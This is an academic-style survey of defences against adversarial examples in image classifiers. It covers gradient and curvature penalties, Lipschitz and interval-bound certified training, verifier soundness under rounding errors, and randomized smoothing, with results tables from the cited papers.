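The first tests of gradient penalties as a defence used weak attacks. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the squared Euclidean length of the gradient on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in different fonts. They chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, which are made for other networks, while keeping at least 97% of normal validation accuracy. At large budgets, above 0.3 per pixel, these networks generally resisted transferred FGSM examples better than adversarially trained networks did. But they seemed vulnerable to examples computed on their own gradients, and the accuracy tests did not include PGD.

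The perturbations needed to fool these networks looked more meaningful. In a pilot study, 11 participants thought that 16.4% of the altered MNIST digits aimed at the penalised network looked most like the attacker's target digit, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network.

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the network's outputs with respect to all the pixels. If the outputs are logits, this penalty closes the loophole in the linear example, because multiplying the weights by 20 also multiplies the Jacobian by 20. They report better robustness than adversarial training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested against FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA (which alters a few pixels at a time), so this result doesn't establish robustness to PGD.

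The method also required second derivatives, which take a lot of computation in large networks. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoided them by estimating the gradient's size from the difference in loss between two nearby points. This let them train an ImageNet model in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. They described the result as competitive with adversarial training, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues concluded five years later that no earlier gradient penalty had been competitive on ImageNet.

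### Penalising curvature

A second-order expansion shows what the gradient penalty leaves out:

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, not the weights as in influence functions. Suppose a penalty cuts the gradient sum from 20 to 2, which reduces the first-order rise in the loss at 8/255 from 0.63 to 0.06. If $s$ is the vector of gradient signs and $s^{\top}Hs$ is 2,000, the curvature adds $\tfrac12 \times 2{,}000 \times (8/255)^2$, or about 0.98. The penalty does not include this curvature term, which now accounts for most of the rise in the loss.

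Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use this approximation to bound the Euclidean length of the smallest change that fools a two-class network. If the loss has to rise by $c$ before the label changes, and $\nu$ is the largest curvature in any direction, the change $r$ satisfies

$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

With $\|g\| = c = 1$, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature $\nu$ approaches 0, and it is 0.5 when $\nu = 4$. The bound holds only where the quadratic approximation does, so it is not a certificate for a real network.

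They also found that adversarial training greatly reduces curvature, and designed a penalty called CURE to produce the same effect without training on attacked images. Penalising curvature in all 3,072 directions would be too expensive, so CURE uses the direction of the gradient's signs, scaled to length 1, where curvature tends to be high. If $z$ is this direction and $h$ a chosen distance, the penalty is

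$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x+hz) - \nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|^2.$$

The curvature penalty is zero if the gradient of the loss is the same at the original image and the displaced image. Training uses the displaced image to measure the change in gradient and does not minimise the loss there.

A network fine-tuned with CURE had 81.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 79.4% and 43.7% with the same architecture. For a wider network, the figures were 83.1% and 41.4% with CURE, and 87.3% and 45.8% with adversarial training. Increasing the attack to 40 or 100 steps lowered the wider CURE network's robust accuracy only to 41.1%, and its accuracy under a gradient-free attack was 44.5%.

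### Local linearisation

CURE compares gradients at two points, but the loss could still bend somewhere else in the budget. Qin and colleagues therefore look for the point where the linear approximation is worst:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|.$$

For any change within the budget,

$$|\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(x)| \le |g\cdot\delta| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

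This inequality is exact, so making both terms on the right small would limit the loss for every perturbation within the budget. But $\gamma$ is hard to compute. Qin and colleagues search for the worst point with a few steps of PGD, which may miss it, so training provides no certificate.

Because of this search, local linearisation is not an alternative to adversarial training, although its inner loop looks for the largest departure from a straight line instead of the highest loss. It does need fewer steps. On ImageNet at 4/255, two steps gave 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same number of processors. Qin and colleagues tested these networks on only 1,000 images, but the small sample cannot explain a 7.3-point difference in robust accuracy.

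At 16/255, local linearisation reduced clean accuracy to 51.2% and gave 6.1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gave similar robust accuracy (6.3%) but higher clean accuracy (64.1%).

### Smooth activations and ImageNet

Gradient penalties became more competitive when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied them to networks with smooth activation functions. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, and its slope with respect to the pixels is constant within each piece. Second derivatives therefore give training little information about how the slope changes at the kinks. GeLU and SiLU are smooth functions with shapes similar to ReLU's, but without the kink.

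To test this, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same 50-layer network with each activation function and attacked it with AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
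| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points with the gradient penalty, but by at most two points with adversarial training. All three networks used the same settings, so the ReLU network might have done better with a weaker penalty. Training failed even with smooth activations when the initial learning rate was high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes.

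They got their best results with Swin-B, a vision transformer that already uses smooth activations, starting from weights from ordinary training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, three PGD steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

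The penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with five passes through the network per batch instead of eight. Neither the penalty nor the starting weights required adversarial examples, so the whole system is an alternative to adversarial training. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%. Both settings lowered clean accuracy by more than six points compared with ordinary training, so the penalty does not avoid the usual loss.

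The gap to adversarial training grows with the perturbation budget, as expected from a first-order method, though it stayed below ten points up to 32/255 under 100-step PGD. The adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255, so one trained for a smaller budget might have a larger lead at that budget.

Measurements of the loss surface are also consistent with this explanation. At clean images, the two networks had the same average gradient length and almost the same curvature. Along the direction of an attack, both rose faster in the network with the gradient penalty.

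Robustness may also depend on where in the image the gradient is large. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B to concentrate the gradient on the edges in each image, without constraining its size. The model reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

### How the penalties fare under stronger attacks

If a penalty only hides the gradient, a stronger attack should reduce accuracy sharply. The table compares weaker and stronger attacks on the same networks. The multi-targeted attack targets each wrong class in turn and succeeds if any of these attempts works.

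| Training | Dataset and budget | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | ImageNet, 4/255 | 52% (FGSM) | 9.78% (100-step PGD) | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty | ImageNet, 4/255 | 54% (100-step PGD) | 51.58% (AutoAttack) | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.66% (50-step PGD) | 39.60% (AutoAttack) | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
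| Three-step adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.85% (50-step PGD) | 42.05% (AutoAttack) | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues |
| CURE, published version | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 39.76% (20-step attack) | 37.57% (multi-targeted) | Qin and colleagues |
| Local linearisation | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.24% (20-step attack) | 51.13% (multi-targeted) | Qin and colleagues |

Only one-step adversarial training collapsed. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced accuracy by 7.1 points with the gradient penalty and 6.8 with three-step adversarial training, so the penalty shows little sign of extra gradient masking. The penalised network also had higher clean accuracy, 77.74% against 69.81%. But both networks' robust accuracies are below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for Madry's 2018 model, so the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline.

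Further checks on the ImageNet result make gradient masking unlikely. Doubling the number of iterations for AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks increased their success by only 0.02%. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, so these were weaker than attacks on the penalised network itself. The checks do not bound the loss, which would require a limit on the network's output that holds for every perturbation within the budget.

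### A penalty without input gradients

Researchers in 2026 have tried to reduce the computation such penalties require. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, estimate a ReLU network's sensitivity without differentiating with respect to the pixels. At each layer, they subtract the values before the ReLU from the values after it and pass the difference through the remaining layers with the ReLUs removed. They add a multiple of the result to the logits and penalise the network if this makes its original prediction less likely.

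On MNIST, the penalty took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, it matched 40-step adversarial training for changes up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length and three-step training up to 2%, but fell behind for larger changes. An ordinary network still had 88.40% accuracy at 7.5%, so there was little robustness to gain at 2% or less. Johnson and Rim do not claim that the method would work on larger images.

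## Bounding how much the output can change

Penalties on the gradient and curvature reduce a network's sensitivity at the points where training measures it, but they guarantee nothing about other points within the perturbation budget. A deterministic certificate for a particular image proves that the network gives the same label to every image within the budget.

There are too many of those images to check one at a time. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 of the 256 possible levels, which allows up to about $10^{3780}$ images. The proof has to cover them all at once, usually by bounding how much the network's outputs can change.

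No later attack within the same threat model can refute a valid certificate, because the proof covers any image the attack might find. An attacker who has a larger budget or measures changes in a different norm may still succeed.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, certifying a misclassified image only guarantees that nearby images get the same wrong label. Certified accuracy therefore counts a certified image only if the network classifies it correctly. Averaging predictions over random noise gives another kind of certificate, which holds only with high probability.

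### The Lipschitz constant

Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores a network gives to the classes. The network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every pair of images,

$$\|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2.$$

With $L = 1$, a change of length 0.1 in the image moves the scores by a total Euclidean distance of at most 0.1.

Suppose a perturbation $\delta$ changes the leading class's score by $a$ and another class's score by $b$. The gap between them changes by $a-b$, whose size is at most $\sqrt2\,\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The worst case is when one score falls as much as the other rises. Since $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, the gap can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. If $M$ is the margin between the top two scores, the label cannot change as long as

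$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354, or about 90/255. Certifying an image at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 would require a margin of about 0.71.

Once $L$ is known, computing the certificate takes only one forward pass through the network. Multiplying all the scores by 100 can stall a gradient-based attack, but it doesn't change the certificate because it multiplies both $M$ and $L$ by 100.

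A large margin does not ensure robustness unless $L$ is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with $L = 1$ had a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Why the layers need to be orthogonal

The usual way to bound $L$ is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. For ReLU it is 1.

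The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant, because one layer may shrink what another stretches. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs the product is about a million, and the certified radius for a margin of 0.5 is 0.0000003 instead of the 0.354 that the true constant would give.

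Dividing each layer's weights by its largest singular value doesn't help. Each layer in the example would then preserve one coordinate and shrink the other to a quarter of its size. The product of the constants would be 1, but every pair of layers would shrink its input by the same factor of four, so after ten pairs the margin would be about a million times smaller.

Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems. They satisfy $W^\top W = I$, so they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. All their singular values are 1, so the product of the constants is also 1 and the signal does not shrink.

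The simplest way to encourage this is to add a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the training loss. The penalty makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, so it doesn't strictly limit $L$.

Designers can instead compute each matrix from unrestricted parameters $\theta$ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, such as $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$. In two dimensions this is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. The program must recompute the matrix and differentiate through the formula at every training step, and many versions for convolutions also need Fourier transforms. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by building the matrices from reflections. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports a slowdown of only about 10% compared with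 ordinary convolutions on ImageNet.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes the optimiser instead. It starts with orthogonal matrices, removes the part of each gradient that would break orthogonality, and applies the rest as a small rotation. A short series approximates the rotation, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also replaces convolutions. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges can preserve length only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. This made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters. By the paper's count, most earlier Lipschitz networks had 32 million or fewer.

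ReLU discards negative values, so many Lipschitz networks sort values or take their absolute value instead. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A network with $L = 1$ can still have margins close to zero, so training has to enlarge them. One suitable loss is

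$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon - M(x,y)\big),$$

where $M(x,y)$ is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero once the margin is large enough for a certificate at $\varepsilon$. It depends only on the clean image, so training needs no adversarial examples.

### Passing a box through the network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1, its inputs are 0.5 and 0.3, and each input can change by up to 0.1. The first input then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest output is $2 \times 0.4 - 0.4 = 0.4$, and the highest is $2 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 1.0$.

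The same calculation works for a whole layer. If the inputs lie in a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs of a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ lie in a box with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, the program applies the function to both ends of each range. The last box gives a range for every class's score.

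Suppose the correct class's score lies between 1.0 and 3.0 and the only other class's score lies between 0.5 and 1.5. In the worst case the scores are 1.0 and 1.5, so the bounds don't certify the prediction. The cross-entropy loss is 0.31 at the centre of the box and 0.97 in this worst case. IBP trains the network on the worst-case loss, which can be lowered by raising the correct class's score or by narrowing the box.

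Unlike adversarial training, IBP never searches for a harmful image. It computes the loss at the worst corner of the box, which may be a combination of scores that no image within the budget produces. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst case, whereas an attack finds a lower bound.

The boxes are often much too wide. Suppose a second neuron has the same inputs and weights as the one above. The two outputs are always equal, so their difference is zero, but IBP treats them as independent values between 0.4 and 1.0 and puts the difference between −0.6 and 0.6. These errors build up from layer to layer. Training can keep the boxes narrow, but this restricts what the network can learn and lowers its clean accuracy.

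### Complete and incomplete verification

IBP is an incomplete verifier, meaning it may fail to certify a robust image. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that an image is robust or finds an adversarial example.

Most complete verifiers for ReLU networks use branch and bound. A ReLU is linear once the verifier fixes whether its input is positive or negative. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be either, bounds the network's output in both cases, and splits again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. Thirty undecided ReLUs could require about a billion cases, so evaluators set a time limit and count unresolved images as uncertified.

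This makes it hard to certify an adversarially trained network after the fact. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) tried α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, on several such networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it certified none of the first ten images for any network. One of these networks had 41.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, so the failure to certify it does not show that it lacked robustness.

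Even on a competition benchmark based on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, α,β-CROWN resolved only 87.5% of cases, finding 137 proofs and 38 counterexamples, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

### Hybrids that use attacks again

The networks with the best results from interval training now also train on adversarial examples. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the loss on a PGD example and the IBP loss:

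$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PGD}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IBP}}.$$

SABR uses an attack to find a harmful point and passes only a small box around it through the network. Two methods from 2026 add an adversarially trained teacher. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-DIST, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give attacked images the probabilities the teacher gives to clean ones.

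These losses no longer bound the worst case, but the certificates are still valid because a complete verifier checks the finished network. The hybrids train on adversarial examples, so unlike plain IBP and the Lipschitz networks above, they are not alternatives to adversarial training.

### Certified accuracy and the clean accuracy lost

In the table below, the LipNeXt results come from Hu and colleagues, the ImageNet 64×64 result from De Palma, and the rest from Melis and colleagues. SortNet is a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

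| Method | Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, with generated images | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | $L_2$, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | $L_2$, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| IBP | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% |
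| AD-CERT (hybrid) | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| IBP | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| AD-CERT (hybrid) | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CC-DIST (hybrid) | ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | $L_\infty$, 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% |

LipNeXt's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about two points below that of the standard network on RobustBench, but its certificates cover only small changes. An $L_2$ budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 36 levels, or 1,296 values by one level each. Certified accuracy falls by 26 points as the budget rises from 36/255 to 108/255, and even 108/255 is below the standard $L_2$ budget of 0.5.

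The result also depends on extra data. Without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is far below the 84.19% that the ordinary transformer reached in the gradient-penalty experiments. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 is only half a percentage point above that of BRONet, an earlier Lipschitz network from Lai and colleagues, which needed generated images to reach 40.7%.

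Clean accuracy falls much more for $L_\infty$ certificates at 8/255. IBP misclassifies more than half of the clean CIFAR-10 images, and even SortNet's clean accuracy is 40 points lower than the standard network's. The leading adversarially trained network has 73.71% robust accuracy at this budget but no certificate.

A better verifier would do little to close this gap, because AutoAttack left AD-CERT with 36.69% robust accuracy at 8/255, less than one point above its certified accuracy. Nearly all the uncertified images therefore have adversarial examples or are misclassified even without an attack. The adversarially trained teacher, which has the same architecture, had 73.55% clean accuracy, 20 points more than the student.

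The hybrids have barely improved certified accuracy at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four methods with the same search procedure and compared the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy that each achieved. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP gave the best combinations. At 8/255, the methods were close, and IBP and its variant CROWN-IBP did best where clean accuracy was higher.

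Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test images. Choosing them with separate validation images gave consistently worse results on CIFAR-10. Published certified accuracies therefore probably overstate the share of new images that could be certified, though this doesn't invalidate any individual certificate.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

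Training with IBP's wide boxes often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds should restrict the network less. Jovanović and Balunović (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, explain this by two other properties of the bounds, whether they change continuously and how sensitive they are to changes in the weights.

A tight bound can jump when the weights change slightly, as a single ReLU shows. One common method encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. The lower line is either zero or the input itself, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. If the input lies between −0.51 and 0.49, the lower line is zero. If a small weight update shifts that range to −0.49 to 0.51, the lower line becomes the input itself, and the lower limit at the left end drops from 0 to −0.49. Under IBP, the same update only changes the output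 range from 0–0.49 to 0–0.51.

Such jumps can make the training loss rise suddenly after a tiny update, and the gradient does not indicate them. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss to make tight bounds usable in training. After training, the weights no longer change, so the jumps are harmless and verifiers can use tight bounds on networks trained with loose ones.

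### Rounding errors and faulty certifiers

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a certifier whose code had been formally verified. On three ordinary networks, he found pairs of inputs that broke a certificate, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii, an attack on the certified test images did not break any certificates.

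Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger, while barely changing the networks' accuracy. The attack now broke 24 of 9,549 certificates on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates. This attacker can tamper with the model, which an evasion attacker cannot, so the risk is greatest for someone who certifies a network supplied by an untrusted party. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of a computer's operations, and fooled every verifier they tested.

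A certifier can also compute $L$ incorrectly. A common method for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* that an earlier certifier could round the constants for a network with tiny weights down to zero, which would make the certified radius unlimited.

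Murray's new certifier adds a bound on the rounding error to the margin test and uses upper bounds on the singular values. It rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had broken. The stricter test reduced certified accuracy only slightly on every network except the CIFAR-10 one, where the loss was larger but measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of it.

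## Averaging predictions over random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any network, unlike Lipschitz networks and interval training, which get their certificates by restricting the network. The system makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs them through a network $f$ and returns the class that $f$ predicts most often. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed this as a certified defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work has mostly relied on.

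The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to predict for a noisy copy of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn independently for each pixel value. Defenders usually set $\sigma$ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1, which is large for pixel values between 0 and 1. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an $L_2$ norm of about 28, more than fifty times the standard $L_2$ budget.

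### Why a small change cannot swing the vote

Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The network then receives nearly the same mix of noisy images, so the votes can't change much.

To turn this into a radius, suppose $f$ labels at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat", and the defender knows nothing else about $f$. Cohen and colleagues ask which network would lose the most "cat" votes when the cloud shifts. The shift makes a noisy image $z$ more or less common by the factor

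$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x) - \|\delta\|_2^2/2}{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$, and it is smallest for images on the opposite side. The worst network labels only those images "cat", since they become rarest after the shift. It is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$.

Along that one direction, the noise follows an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. The "cat" side holds a share $p$ of the noisy copies if the boundary is at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. After the shift, its share is

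$$\Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

"Cat" keeps winning while this share is above one half, which means while

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. For the worst possible $f$, a change of length 0.5 would reduce the "cat" share from 90% to 61%, and a change of length 0.64 would reduce it to one half. The share falls no further for any other $f$, so the guarantee holds for every network.

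Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone, because for any change to the input beyond that radius, some network with the same vote share would give a different answer. Lecuyer and others had earlier proved valid guarantees, but with smaller radii.

The result is also a Lipschitz bound. Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. This bound does not depend on the network's depth, whereas the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can grow quickly as layers are added.

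### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the exact vote share for a deep network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would favour a class that had won by luck.
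3. Compute a lower confidence limit $p$ for the candidate's share, set so that the true share has at most a 0.1% chance of being lower.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return the candidate with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise abstain.

If 90,300 of the 100,000 votes are for "cat", the lower limit is about 0.900, which gives the radius of 0.64 from the example above.

The number of votes also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ votes agree, the lower limit is $0.001^{1/n}$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.75 with 100 votes and 1.91 with 100,000. Therefore, at each noise level, certified accuracy drops to zero beyond some radius, however good the network is.

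The system needs fewer votes if it only has to return a label. It compares the top two classes and abstains if the lead could be due to chance. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 votes per image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker who stays inside the certified radius has almost no chance of getting a wrong label, but can make the system abstain more often. In the same example, a change of length 0.5 is inside the radius but might leave "cat" with only 61% of the votes. A system with 100 votes would then abstain, because a lead of 61 to 39 isn't decisive at the 0.1% level. With 1,000 votes, a lead of 610 to 390 would be.

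### The vote and the network behind it

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$, not to $f$ on its own. If the system runs $f$ once on the image without noise, a change far smaller than the certified radius may still fool $f$. The system must take the vote over noisy copies of every image to get the certified protection.

Anyone testing the defence beyond the certified radius has to attack the vote as well. Let $F_y$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Salman and colleagues compared two quantities that an attacker might try to raise:

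$$-\log \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[F_y(x+\delta+\eta)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[-\log F_y(x+\delta+\eta)\big].$$

Suppose the network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 on two noisy copies of an input. Lowering the second to 0.0001 raises the average of the negative log probabilities by 1.15, although the network already misclassified that copy. The same change barely affects the negative log of the average probability, so an attack that maximises this quantity concentrates on the copy that the network still classifies correctly. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximising the average of the negative logs, but attacks based on it were ineffective.

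A large certified radius does not show that an image is unmodified, because an attacker who can make larger changes can move a picture of a dog deep into the "cat" region. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that certified robustness does not yet imply security.

### Making the network tolerate noise

An ordinary network is not trained on heavily noisy images, so its predictions on them are close to useless. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) certified only 4% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 with an ordinary 50-layer network.

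The simplest remedy is to add noise with the same $\sigma$ to the training images. Cohen and colleagues did this and certified 49% at the same radius.

Salman, Yang and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training. At each training step, they attacked the smoothed classifier, using up to eight noise draws to estimate the gradient, and then trained on noisy copies of the attacked image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 56%. Ordinary adversarial training of $f$, with attacks on $f$ itself, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. The combined method needs adversarial examples, so it isn't an alternative to adversarial training, but its certificates are just as valid.

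Another approach puts a denoiser in front of the classifier without changing the classifier itself. In the 2020 paper, training denoisers to preserve the classifier's label as well as the pixel values raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%, or to 31% without access to the classifier's weights. A customer could therefore protect someone else's image-recognition service, and the paper includes tests of this on services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

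Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise. During training, the model receives images of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\eta', \qquad \eta' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where a higher step number $t$ means more noise. The defender adds noise with the chosen $\sigma$, finds the step where $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ and runs the model once. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. This certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 without retraining either model.

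Diffusion models normally generate an image over many steps, but a single step worked better for denoising images before classification. Each of the usual steps adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the model replaces it with invented detail that can belong to another class. A sampler that adds no noise avoids this. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 1$, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, and a stronger classifier's from 50.8% to 54.0%.

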